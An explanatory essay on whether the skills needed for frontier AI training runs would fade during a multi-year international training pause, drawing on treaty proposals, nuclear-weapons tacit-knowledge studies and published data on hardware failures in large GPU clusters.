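# Would frontier AI know-how survive a long training pause?

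## What a training pause would stop, and why skill matters to it

A training pause is an agreed halt, lasting years, to AI training runs above a set size. Nobody has tried one. Most people who propose it think that AI systems far more capable than humans could escape human control, and they want governments to hold back development until researchers know how to make such systems safe. In most versions, companies may keep running the models they already have but may not make bigger or more capable ones.

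A state that signs such an agreement may later withdraw from it. How much that would matter depends partly on how fast the state could then train the model it had promised not to train, which depends in turn on whether it still has people who know how. After eight years without a very large training run, a team might have lost the skill, but it might also find nearly everything it needs in old code, old papers and the AI models it kept using.

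### What happens in a frontier training run

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, software has the model predict what comes next in a huge body of text, code and other data, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model with suitable software and chips, without knowing how to train one. So a pause can leave existing models in use, and someone who owns a good model may not be able to make the next one.

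A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted, with tens of thousands of AI chips or more training a single model for weeks or months. Developers measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. One H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the field's yardstick, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 50,000 of them would perform about 10^26 in two months.

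Before the big run, engineers choose its settings by extrapolating from many small trial runs. During the two months of training, the chips must exchange results constantly, and a single faulty one can stall the rest, so the engineers save copies of the weights as they go and restart from the last good copy when something breaks. They also watch the error curve. If it jumps, someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy or change a setting, while a very expensive cluster is running.

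### Two proposals

The stricter of the two best-developed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concluded that every course it examined except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then set out a draft treaty to bring about a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces two thresholds. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring to train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could train freely below 10^22.

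That ceiling is low enough that the draft would have outlawed the training of both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, a thousand H100s would reach the ceiling in about a month, and the two-month run on 50,000 chips would exceed it a hundredfold. To catch secret runs, the coalition would gather chips into monitored facilities, with inspectors on site at first, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) anywhere else. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

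Existing models would keep running during the halt. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so the draft also restricts some AI research, and the parties could change the thresholds later. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

The other plan is "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year scenario, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. A contributor outlined it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them into data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of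 the scenario's supplements. Training then resumes with nearly all research open to the public, and the two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability in step.

Under the plan, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. It stays there for roughly five years while vast numbers of AI systems at that level work on making more capable ones safe. Superintelligence is planned for 2040, but the pause may continue indefinitely if the safety problem is still unsolved by then, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

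The two halts would affect skill quite differently. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would cap the computation used in training, so nobody could lawfully do a very large run. Under Plan A, which limits what a model can do, research data centres would still host training runs, and a company could presumably train another large model within the capability limit even while that limit stayed fixed. Any worry or hope that skill will fade therefore applies mainly to the MIRI draft and to an option that the transparency supplement calls "Shut it all down" and likens to MIRI's.

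Neither plan is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist, and no government has since signed an agreement to stop large training runs. When Plan A appeared, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Semafor noted that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, were already criticising the idea.

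### Breakout time

The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. For a training pause, breakout time is the time between a state's decision to leave the agreement openly and its completion of a prohibited model. (A state that trains in secret while still a member is cheating, which is a separate problem.)

Negotiators have reason to care about breakout time because agreements of this kind tend to end. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, which held for a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. There may also be little to stop a member from leaving. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a pessimistic case in which no member can switch off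 another's data centres and the main penalty for leaving is a damaged reputation. In that case, breakout time is all the time the other members have to bargain, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. They will be tempted to prepare for a restart from the first day if they believe it is three months, and somewhat less so if they believe it is three years.

A state that breaks out needs chips, electric power, training data and people who know how, and then it has to carry out the run. It can assemble the first four side by side, so to a first approximation

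$$T_{\text{breakout}} = \max(T_{\text{chips}}, T_{\text{power}}, T_{\text{data}}, T_{\text{people}}) + T_{\text{run}}$$

where each $T$ is the time that one part takes. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that chips, power and data take six months and the run takes three. A team that needs four months to get back into form adds nothing, because it would have been waiting for the chips anyway, and breakout takes nine months. A team that needs eighteen months stretches it to twenty-one. The formula is too neat in one respect: engineers relearn large-scale training largely by doing it, so some of the relearning cannot start until the chips are there, and it shows up as failed runs.

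How long the other parts take depends heavily on what the agreement lets states keep. For a state that must build from nothing, Finke gives figures of around four months, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months, the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. Finke uses these figures to recommend that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws. Under the MIRI draft, though, a departing state might have to build very little. Its chips would already be in large, powered facilities, running existing models. It could expel the inspectors and switch the chips to training, provided that the links between them were fast enough. That might take only weeks, in which case even a modest loss of skill could be what delays the state.

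At the opposite extreme, a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying the chip factories and their machines, and dispersing their teams so that their institutional knowledge disappears. The commenter guessed that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again. If that is right, it would hardly matter whether the people who train models had lost some of their skill, since they would have a decade or more to practise before the chips arrived.

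### The argument that skill would decay

That comment is about chip-making, but the idea behind it, that knowledge held by working teams is lost when they stop working, also applies to training. Know-how here means everything a developer must know to complete a frontier run. Some of it is explicit, meaning someone has written it down or coded it so that others can use it without meeting the author. The rest is tacit, meaning people and teams hold it but nobody has fully written it down, perhaps because nobody could.

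1. Frontier training depends on tacit knowledge. An engineer who sees an odd wobble in the error curve and rightly leaves it alone is using some.
2. Part of that knowledge gets practice only in very large runs. If certain faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, a team that trains on a thousand will never meet them.
3. Skills that nobody practises decay, in individuals and in teams.
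4. Documents and existing AI models do not replace what decays. A log records that the team rewound the run on a certain day, and may well omit how the team knew it should.
5. The work that the agreement permits, such as smaller training runs, running existing models and safety research, does not keep the skill up.
6. The people disperse. They retire or change fields, and a team that worked well together no longer exists even if each of its members remembers a good deal.
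7. Relearning would take longer than the other steps of a breakout.

The conclusion is that a pause would lengthen breakout time even if nobody destroyed chips or policed ideas. The longer the pause lasted, the fewer people would be able to break the agreement quickly, so it would become safer to live under.

The premises depend on one another. If permitted work does keep the skill up, the third premise matters little, and the sixth is much weaker too, since engineers who still have the work have less reason to leave. Nearly all the premises are also matters of degree. Some tacit knowledge surely exists, and some of it surely fades, but a loss that a good team could make up in six weeks would satisfy the first six premises and still fail the seventh in most versions of a breakout. The length of the pause matters as well, because two idle years would test the third premise very differently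 from twenty.

Even if the argument is sound, the loss of skill that slows a party abandoning the pause also slows everyone once the parties agree that it is safe to resume training.

### The case against

The opposing view accepts that people forget, but holds that most of what a restarting team needs is explicit and will last. The code, settings, logs and a large published literature still exist, and under Plan A the record would be far fuller. The transparency supplement expresses doubt that anyone can keep new algorithms secret while researchers come and go, because algorithmic progress is "often memorizable". Ideas that one person can memorize are also hard for a whole profession to lose.

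Existing models would also help preserve know-how. They can read the old record, write and debug training code, and answer a newcomer's questions at any hour. In Plan A, the long pause begins only once AI systems match the best human experts, who presumably include the best training engineers, so it is hard to see what irreplaceable human skill would be left to decay. The MIRI draft would freeze capabilities earlier, so the argument is weaker there but still applies.

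Some relevant work would continue during a pause. A legal training run of just under 10^24 FLOP could still occupy a thousand chips for a month, and much of the engineering would be familiar to anyone who has worked on a larger run. Serving existing models to the public also requires keeping very large clusters running reliably every day. A team restarting frontier training would be better placed than the first team to do it, because it would know that the goal is reachable and roughly what success looks like.

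A further objection is that breakout time would fall even if all seven premises were true. Finke observes that a limit on computation alone would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models people are still allowed to train. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about hardware, saying that a model that takes a city-sized data centre today may one day take only the kind of machine a university owns. A training run that needed 50,000 chips when the pause began might then need only 5,000 when it ended. People would have lost the skills specific to the largest clusters, but they would no longer need them. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research partly to prevent this, so the objection is weaker against it to the extent that the restrictions hold.

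Governments would also expect skills to decay. One that feared a rival would leave the agreement could pay engineers to stay in practice as far as the rules allowed, and one that planned to leave could start retraining people before it announced anything. Finke expects something like this from companies under an agreement with a fixed end date. If they were confident it would lapse, they could spend the last stretch preparing. Anyone who secretly broke the agreement would be even better off. In reply to the proposal to dismantle the chip industry, a Plan A co-author imagined a hidden project with 100,000 chips that works on through the 2030s and makes its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient. Its engineers would have had years of practice at large-scale training while everyone else's had none.

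## Tacit knowledge and the claim that a technology can be uninvented

The argument that skill would decay assumes that frontier training depends on tacit knowledge. Sociologists have studied such knowledge since the 1970s, and the boldest claim based on it concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if people stopped designing the bomb and trained no successors, they would have uninvented it in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it.

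### Explicit and tacit knowledge

MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines*. The article defines explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", and tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly".

Some knowledge stays tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, though its owner easily could. Other knowledge stays tacit because its owner cannot put it into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. A government that saw a long pause coming could pay engineers to record the first kind, but it could do little about the second.

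Know-how can sit in individuals, in teams or in artefacts such as tools and code, and it can move between them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory typically had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and now a laboratory buys the machine and trains someone to operate it. Particle accelerators followed a similar path. In the 1930s, published papers were not enough, and a physicist who wanted a cyclotron had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Today a chip factory can order an accelerator from a supplier.

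A team has knowledge and habits that no member has alone, such as who checks whose work and whose doubts to take seriously. At the American weapons laboratories, younger designers brought their simulation results to colleagues who had seen real tests, and no design went into production without long and often harsh peer review. An employer who hired five people from a team of fifty would get their individual skills but little of what the team knew and did as a group.

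Artefacts last longest. A program runs just as well after its author has died, as long as someone has a machine to run it on. But its new owner may not know why the author made a particular choice, which makes it harder to judge whether that choice still makes sense when circumstances change.

### Collins's laser study

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins found a way to detect knowledge that its owners cannot state. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories were trying to build their own. Collins asked the scientists in interviews where each group had learned to build it.

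No group had built a working laser from published papers alone. Almost all the groups that succeeded had visited a group with a working laser or dealt directly with one in some other way. Talking to someone who knew the literature but had never built the device did not help, and some groups failed even after a visit. Collins could conclude that the papers left out something necessary, even without knowing what it was, because otherwise at least one of the groups that only read them should have succeeded.

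Part of what they left out turned out to be the length of a wire. One lead in the electrical circuit had to be short, and for some time nobody had realised this, including people whose lasers worked. Visitors who copied an odd-looking arrangement of the components got the short lead along with it. This knowledge was perfectly easy to write down once someone had noticed it, but nobody could have asked the original builders to record it, because they did not know that they were relying on it. (American weapons plants later had similar trouble with Fogbank, a warhead material.)

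The study covered only a handful of laboratories, and some of them were rivals. A scientist who leaves a detail out of a paper to stay ahead, then lets it slip to a visitor, produces the same pattern as one who cannot put the detail into words. The difference is important for a training pause because a company still has its secrets on file after ten years, whereas knowledge that nobody put into words lasts only if people retain it.

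### The case for uninventing the bomb

The uninvention argument has three premises. The first is that making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge. The second is that people pass tacit knowledge on by working together, so it dies out if a generation has no apprentices. The third is that nobody can recover lost tacit knowledge by copying, because no complete set of instructions exists, so recreating it may be as hard as creating it was. If all three are true, then after a long enough gap, a state with all the old drawings would still face something like the original project.

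MacKenzie and Spinardi devote most of their paper to showing that building the bomb takes tacit knowledge. They start with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists had expected an easy job. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that once there was enough plutonium, the bomb would be obvious. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the extra work came from a gap in the physics, since plutonium from reactors was so prone to early fission that the simplest design would not work. But much of it was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that molten plutonium would not dissolve.

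This shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but not quite that the missing knowledge was tacit. Metallurgy and explosives engineering also have textbooks, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that historians have not examined the record with this question in mind.

They also examine the programmes of the countries that followed. If drawings and physics were enough, a programme that had both should have been much quicker than the first.

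| Programme | Began | First test | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No sign of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, the team's scientific leader, said these did little to reduce the number of experiments they had to do. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory after returning. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make the plutonium crucibles, and Britain took five years to copy the bomb. American officials have said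 China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the implosion system.

These durations are weak evidence by themselves, because each programme also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union had to do so in a country the war had wrecked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from such a record how many months the design takes.

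Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is the case that avoids this problem, because it could draw on the national stock of material and on Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled, and one of them left the test tower standing. But Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, cores of uranium hydride, so the failures are weak evidence about whether they could have copied a Los Alamos bomb from the files, though Dennis emphasises them as a sign of missing tacit knowledge. The first test of every foreign programme seems to have worked, which counts against any strong version of the tacit knowledge argument.

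### What the designers said about judgment

The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, most of them American. By the late 1980s, they had simulation programs of up to a million lines, which they called codes. If explicit knowledge could ever replace experience in weapons design, it should have done so in these laboratories.

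The designers insisted that it had not. The codes left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, and designers had to adjust them to match the results of real explosions. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield counted as pretty good. Designers filled the gap with judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and for how age, temperature or a quirk of production would affect a particular weapon. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and given up.

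Many of these people were fighting a ban on nuclear testing at the time, so it was convenient for them to believe that their judgment was irreplaceable and that only tests could maintain it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment. Their better reply is that the laboratories' computing specialists, who had an incentive to promote the codes, did not claim that the codes were enough either.

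Older staff also remembered an earlier pause, when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior people left towards the end of that time, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more, with no explosions to contradict them. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen in the warheads, would affect performance. This cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. The episode suggests that an idle team's own assessment of its skill may be unreliable.

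### How long a gap, and how much would be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest a gap of two generations. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes the reason for such a long gap, which is that the knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die without training anyone. Hardly anyone on a training team would die of old age in an eight-year pause. A halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty might require, would be much closer to the two generations in the original argument. For anything shorter, the case that know-how would be lost has to rest on people forgetting it or leaving the field, and the uninvention argument offers much less evidence about that.

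Even after two generations, they do not expect states to start from nothing. Everyone would still know that the bomb is possible and roughly which routes to it worked. Such knowledge let the Soviet Union concentrate on plutonium at first after 1945, whereas the Americans had pursued several routes at once. Related skills would also survive in other trades. Reactor engineers handle and machine nuclear materials, and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape a blast.

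The need for judgment also depends on how ambitious the design is. The designers in the interviews had spent their careers on compact weapons that worked close to the point of failure, while a big, crude bomb leaves more room for error. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore had three physicists with no weapons experience design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources.

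A state can buy some of what it needs to build a nuclear weapon, as Iraq tried to do from the 1970s. It acquired furnaces, a press for explosive lenses, high-speed cameras and computer programs, but by 1991 it still had no complete, practical design. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. That is probably right, though Iraq also faced other obstacles. An Israeli air raid destroyed one of its reactors in 1981, and it seems to have wanted a warhead small enough for a Scud missile, which was harder to make than the first American bombs.

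Dennis, writing for American intelligence analysts, says that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. This claim about delay is more modest than the claim that a technology can be uninvented, but it still stands, and it is the one that matters for breakout time.

### Knowledge between trades, and its deliberate dismantling

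Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who studied the weapons laboratories, objected in 2007 that this account attributes the knowledge to too few people. Many trades share it, and each must also know how to work with the others, which Sims called transactional knowledge. He also argued that when a practice stops, such knowledge changes along with whatever people do instead, rather than simply vanishing. He saw this at the laboratories after explosive testing ended in 1992.

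MacKenzie and Spinardi's material contains a good example of what he meant. Bomb parts arrive with small nicks and scratches, and scrapping or fully testing every one would cost far too much. So the factories reported doubtful parts to the laboratories, and in the late 1980s Livermore's designers were ruling on 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system. The factory worker had to know which scratches to report, the designer had to know how seriously to take each report, and neither could have done the other's job.

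The kind of knowledge Sims describes is fragile because it depends on people on both sides of the exchange staying. But people also practice it whenever the same trades deal with one another on other jobs. During a training pause, engineers who serve existing models to the public would keep talking to the people who run the clusters.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of knowledge as something a government could bring about on purpose. Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, competences, meanings and institutions that holds together only while people keep funding it, recruiting for it and believing in it. Disarmament means separating these elements, which may then disappear, lie dormant until someone reconnects them, or become part of another system. A government that wants them to stay separate also has to set up new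 institutions to manage the end of the weapons complex.

Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, nobody makes or uses the technology any more, but the rest of the system is still in place and reversal can be straightforward. In strong decline, the materials are destroyed or the people who knew how are gone, and rebuilding the system is very difficult. He does not think any process can guarantee that a decline is permanent, since a state that wanted the bomb regardless of time and cost would probably get it. The aim is to make that harder. As an example of how such a decline can begin without anyone ordering it, he cites the United States in the 1990s, when nuclear work lost status and career prospects until the government stepped in.

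By this standard, a training pause like the one MIRI proposes would be a weak decline. The chips would stay in powered data centres, the old models would still be running, and many of the engineers would still have jobs in the field. The reader who wanted to wreck the chip factories and scatter their staff was asking for a strong decline. If the people designing a pause want the loss of skill to help protect the agreement, they would have to plan for that loss, and Ritchie's framework suggests they would need to work on hardware and institutions as well as people.

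### Decay, obsolescence and dispersal

People who say that a skill "has been lost" may mean any of three things, and they have different consequences for breakout.

Decay is the loss of the skill itself. It happens when a designer's judgment worsens after fifteen years without seeing a test, or when the last person who could make a certain part dies. Only practice can remedy it, and practicing frontier training may require chips that the agreement forbids.

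With obsolescence, the skill survives but the equipment it applied to has changed. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists who had to convert two-dimensional codes for Cray supercomputers into three-dimensional ones for machines with a quite different architecture. Similarly, an engineer who knows H100 clusters thoroughly may find much of that knowledge worthless on the chips of ten years later. Without a pause, engineers would also have had to learn the new chips, but gradually. If the pause agreement also stops chip design from advancing, the old skill keeps its value.

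Dispersal leaves each person's skill intact but breaks up the team. Many of the Los Alamos scientists went back to universities after 1945, still able to design a bomb. A state can reverse dispersal faster than decay if it can find the people and either hire or conscript them, but they then have to become a team again. The British veterans of Los Alamos were in a worse position, because even together they had never covered the whole job.

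When a team performs badly after a long break, the cause is usually both that its members have dispersed and that their skills have decayed. Attributing the entire shortfall to decay would mislead a negotiator, because a state that has kept a register of its former engineers has dealt with much of the dispersal but none of the decay.

### How much of AI training is tacit?

Some parts of frontier training look much like weapon design. In both, full-scale trials are rare and very expensive, so people predict their results from smaller or simulated ones. An engineer who chooses the settings for a huge run by extrapolating from small runs is in much the same position as a weapon designer using a simulation code. Both can use the method where someone has checked it against full-scale results, but beyond that range they have to rely on judgment.

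Training runs, like nuclear tests, also produce results that are hard to interpret. Weapons designers complained to MacKenzie and Spinardi that a test showed only the combined effect of everything that had happened, so several wrong theories could fit the result. Similarly, a finished model's scores don't show which of the many choices about data and settings produced them. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the run with one thing changed, which is hardly affordable at full scale.

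Nuclear weapons built to the same design differed in small ways, and the laboratories relied on experienced people to judge whether the differences mattered. Chips of the same model in a training cluster can also differ, and someone has to decide whether an odd result comes from a faulty chip or from the training method.

Most of the rest is different, because what a training team produces, apart from the model itself, is largely code, configuration files and processed data, which anyone can copy exactly. This takes no manual skill, unlike machining a sphere or casting an explosive, which can go wrong even with perfect instructions. When engineers learn to deal with a recurring fault, they can often write the remedy into the software, so the next team doesn't have to learn it. The same thing happened with the DNA-copying machine, but software costs nothing to duplicate.

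Training is also far easier to observe than a bomb test. Designers could not put instruments wherever they wanted inside a bomb, because the bomb would then not work, and the explosion destroyed anything nearby. Engineers can record nearly anything during a training run. They can also return to a copy saved before something went wrong and try a different response, which bomb designers could not do with an explosion. A later team with the saved copies and enough chips could do the same with a run that ended ten years earlier.

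Copying code does not give its new owner the judgment to change it, as the weapons designers said of their million-line programs. How much judgment copying leaves out is an empirical question, and Collins's method suggests looking for a developer that completed a frontier run without hiring anyone who had worked on one before. A clear example would be strong evidence against the premise, but not finding one would be much weaker evidence for it, because any company that can afford such a run can also afford to hire experienced people, whether or not it needs them.

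The premise is probably true, but of a smaller part of the work than in the nuclear case. How much it matters depends on what a state that breaks out of the pause wants to build. If it only wants to repeat the largest run from before the pause, it has the settings on file and a record of what went wrong, much like a country that will settle for a big, crude bomb. If it wants to go well beyond any earlier run, it will have to extrapolate, and it would be hampered by the lack of people who had developed their judgment on those runs.

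## Skills that only very large training runs exercise

The second premise of the decay argument is that some of the judgment engineers gain from big training runs is scale-only skill, which people practise only when a run is very large. If engineers could learn this judgment equally well on small runs, it would be in little danger of being lost. The candidates for scale-only skill are coping with constant hardware failure, saving and restarting a run, laying a model out across a huge network, finding chips that miscalculate without warning, handling numerical instability, predicting how a large run will behave from small ones, and keeping reinforcement learning going across many machines. Some of these fit the description much better than others.

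### Hardware failures

The chips in a training cluster mostly update the weights together after each batch of data, so one failed chip holds up all the others.

Suppose a chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, which is nearly six years. If failures are independent of one another, the expected time between failures in a cluster of $N$ chips is

$$M = \frac{50{,}000}{N}\ \text{hours}$$

A cluster of 1,000 chips would run for 50 hours between failures, so it would fail about 14 times a month, and an engineer could restart it by hand each time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every 30 minutes, or about 1,440 times a month, so the team would need software that finds the failed chip, replaces it and restarts the run automatically.

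The assumed rate is close to what Meta recorded in training its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 H100s. That is about one unexpected interruption every three hours, or one per 51,000 hours of chip time. About 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1 per cent to faulty chips and 17.2 per cent to their attached memory. Meta still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. It also had a problem that would hardly show on a small cluster. When tens of thousands of chips stop to wait for the same thing, the site's power demand drops all at once and then jumps back.

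The table compares Llama 3 with other runs. A 2024 survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, provides the figures for BLOOM and OPT-175B, two early open models. *LLM360 K2* (2025) provides those for K2, a later one. The last two rows describe newer Meta jobs, which Salpekar, Varma and colleagues discuss in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming eight chips per server for the 32,000-chip job.

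| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| K2 | 480 | about a week | about 80,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 8 hours | about 8,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | about 83,000 |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | about 30,000 |

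These projects did not all count the same things, so small differences mean little. But the rate per chip varies about tenfold, and the highest rate is from a cluster of about a thousand chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar figure from Meta, whose 1,024-chip jobs also failed about every eight hours. Engineers on such clusters got plenty of practice at restarting a broken run, but only very large runs require them to handle a failure every few minutes. Simple extrapolation from smaller clusters can also be badly wrong. In the last two rows, scaling up the 32,000-chip rate in proportion predicts a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, but the actual figure was one every 18 minutes.

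### Saving and restarting

Saving a copy of the run, which engineers call a checkpoint, takes time, so they have to decide how often to do it. If saving takes $C$ minutes and happens every $\tau$ minutes, it uses up a share $C/\tau$ of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, and restarting takes another $R$ minutes. With $M$ now in minutes,

$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

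and the loss is smallest when $\tau = \sqrt{2CM}$.

If saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the thousand-chip team in the example should save about every 77 minutes and would lose 3 per cent of its time. The 100,000-chip team should save about every 8 minutes and would still lose something like 60 per cent, though the formula is crude when losses are that large. If the larger team saved only once an hour, as the smaller team could, it would have only about a one in seven chance of reaching the next checkpoint without a failure.

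Faster saving solves part of this. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that stores copies in the memory of neighbouring machines. It can save after every training step with less than 0.9 per cent overhead, whereas the older practice was to save perhaps every half hour. This nearly removes the first two terms of the formula, but the third term remains. In the worked example, it accounts for a third of all the time at 100,000 chips.

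Meta's trouble with chip failures is among the clearest published examples of a problem that appears only at very large scale. At 32,000 chips, restarting the whole job after each failure took up 3 to 5 per cent of the time. At 100,000 chips, a restart took about 10 minutes even after much work to speed it up, and a failure came every 18 minutes, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model, so that when a chip failed only its group had to restart. Each failure then stalled training for 3 minutes, and useful time rose to 80 per cent. Meta had not needed this method at 32,000 chips, so its engineers would not have learned to build it at that scale.

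### Network and layout

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers split the work. They can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different data, divide the arithmetic inside one layer among several chips, or put successive layers on different chips. Large runs combine all of these methods, and each puts a different load on the network. Almost any arrangement works for a model that fits on a few servers.

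A cluster of 100,000 chips no longer fits in one building. In Meta's cluster, a message between buildings took about 30 times as long as one within a rack, so the engineers kept the constant communication inside each building, and only copies of the model exchanged results between buildings. Opening the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, using Meta's own customised communication software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard methods had become too slow.

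Layout problems start well below that size, though. The engineers who trained Apertus, an open model, on the Swiss supercomputer Alps had to make two changes to the model and retune the network before training would run reliably on 4,096 chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that layouts chosen in small tests were often poor at full scale, so the engineers kept improving them during the real run. In two large runs, they raised the useful work per chip to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level.

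### Wrong answers without an error message

A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong number and keeps running, and because the chips keep combining their results, the error spreads to all of them. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions in the 54-day Llama 3 log to it, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

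At Meta's rate, corruption stopped training about once every 3.5 million chip-hours. On a cluster of a thousand chips, that would be about once every five months, so a team limited to runs of that size might finish several models without having to deal with it.

The 32,000-chip job at Meta gave engineers much more experience. Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical faults. They traced these to seven servers, after investigations that took from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which machine held those weights and ran diagnostics on it. They also built a tool that makes each server repeat the same piece of training, so they can spot any machine that produces a different result.

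### Instability in the error curve

A sudden jump in a model's training error, called a loss spike, may come from bad data, a bad setting, a software bug or a faulty chip, or it may not signal a problem at all. ByteDance's engineers sometimes respond by skipping the data involved or changing the settings. Settings that work for a small model can make a larger one unstable, and a long run gives rare events more time to happen, so a trial run without problems is only weak evidence that the full run will go well.

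Still, some of the hardest documented debugging happened at a modest scale. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand chips in which an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days rerunning the job, switching features on and off and swapping pieces of code, without finding the cause. It was a timing error in one small routine, which corrupted a few rows of a table when certain rare patterns appeared in the data. By the time the error curve moved, most of the chips held corrupted numbers.

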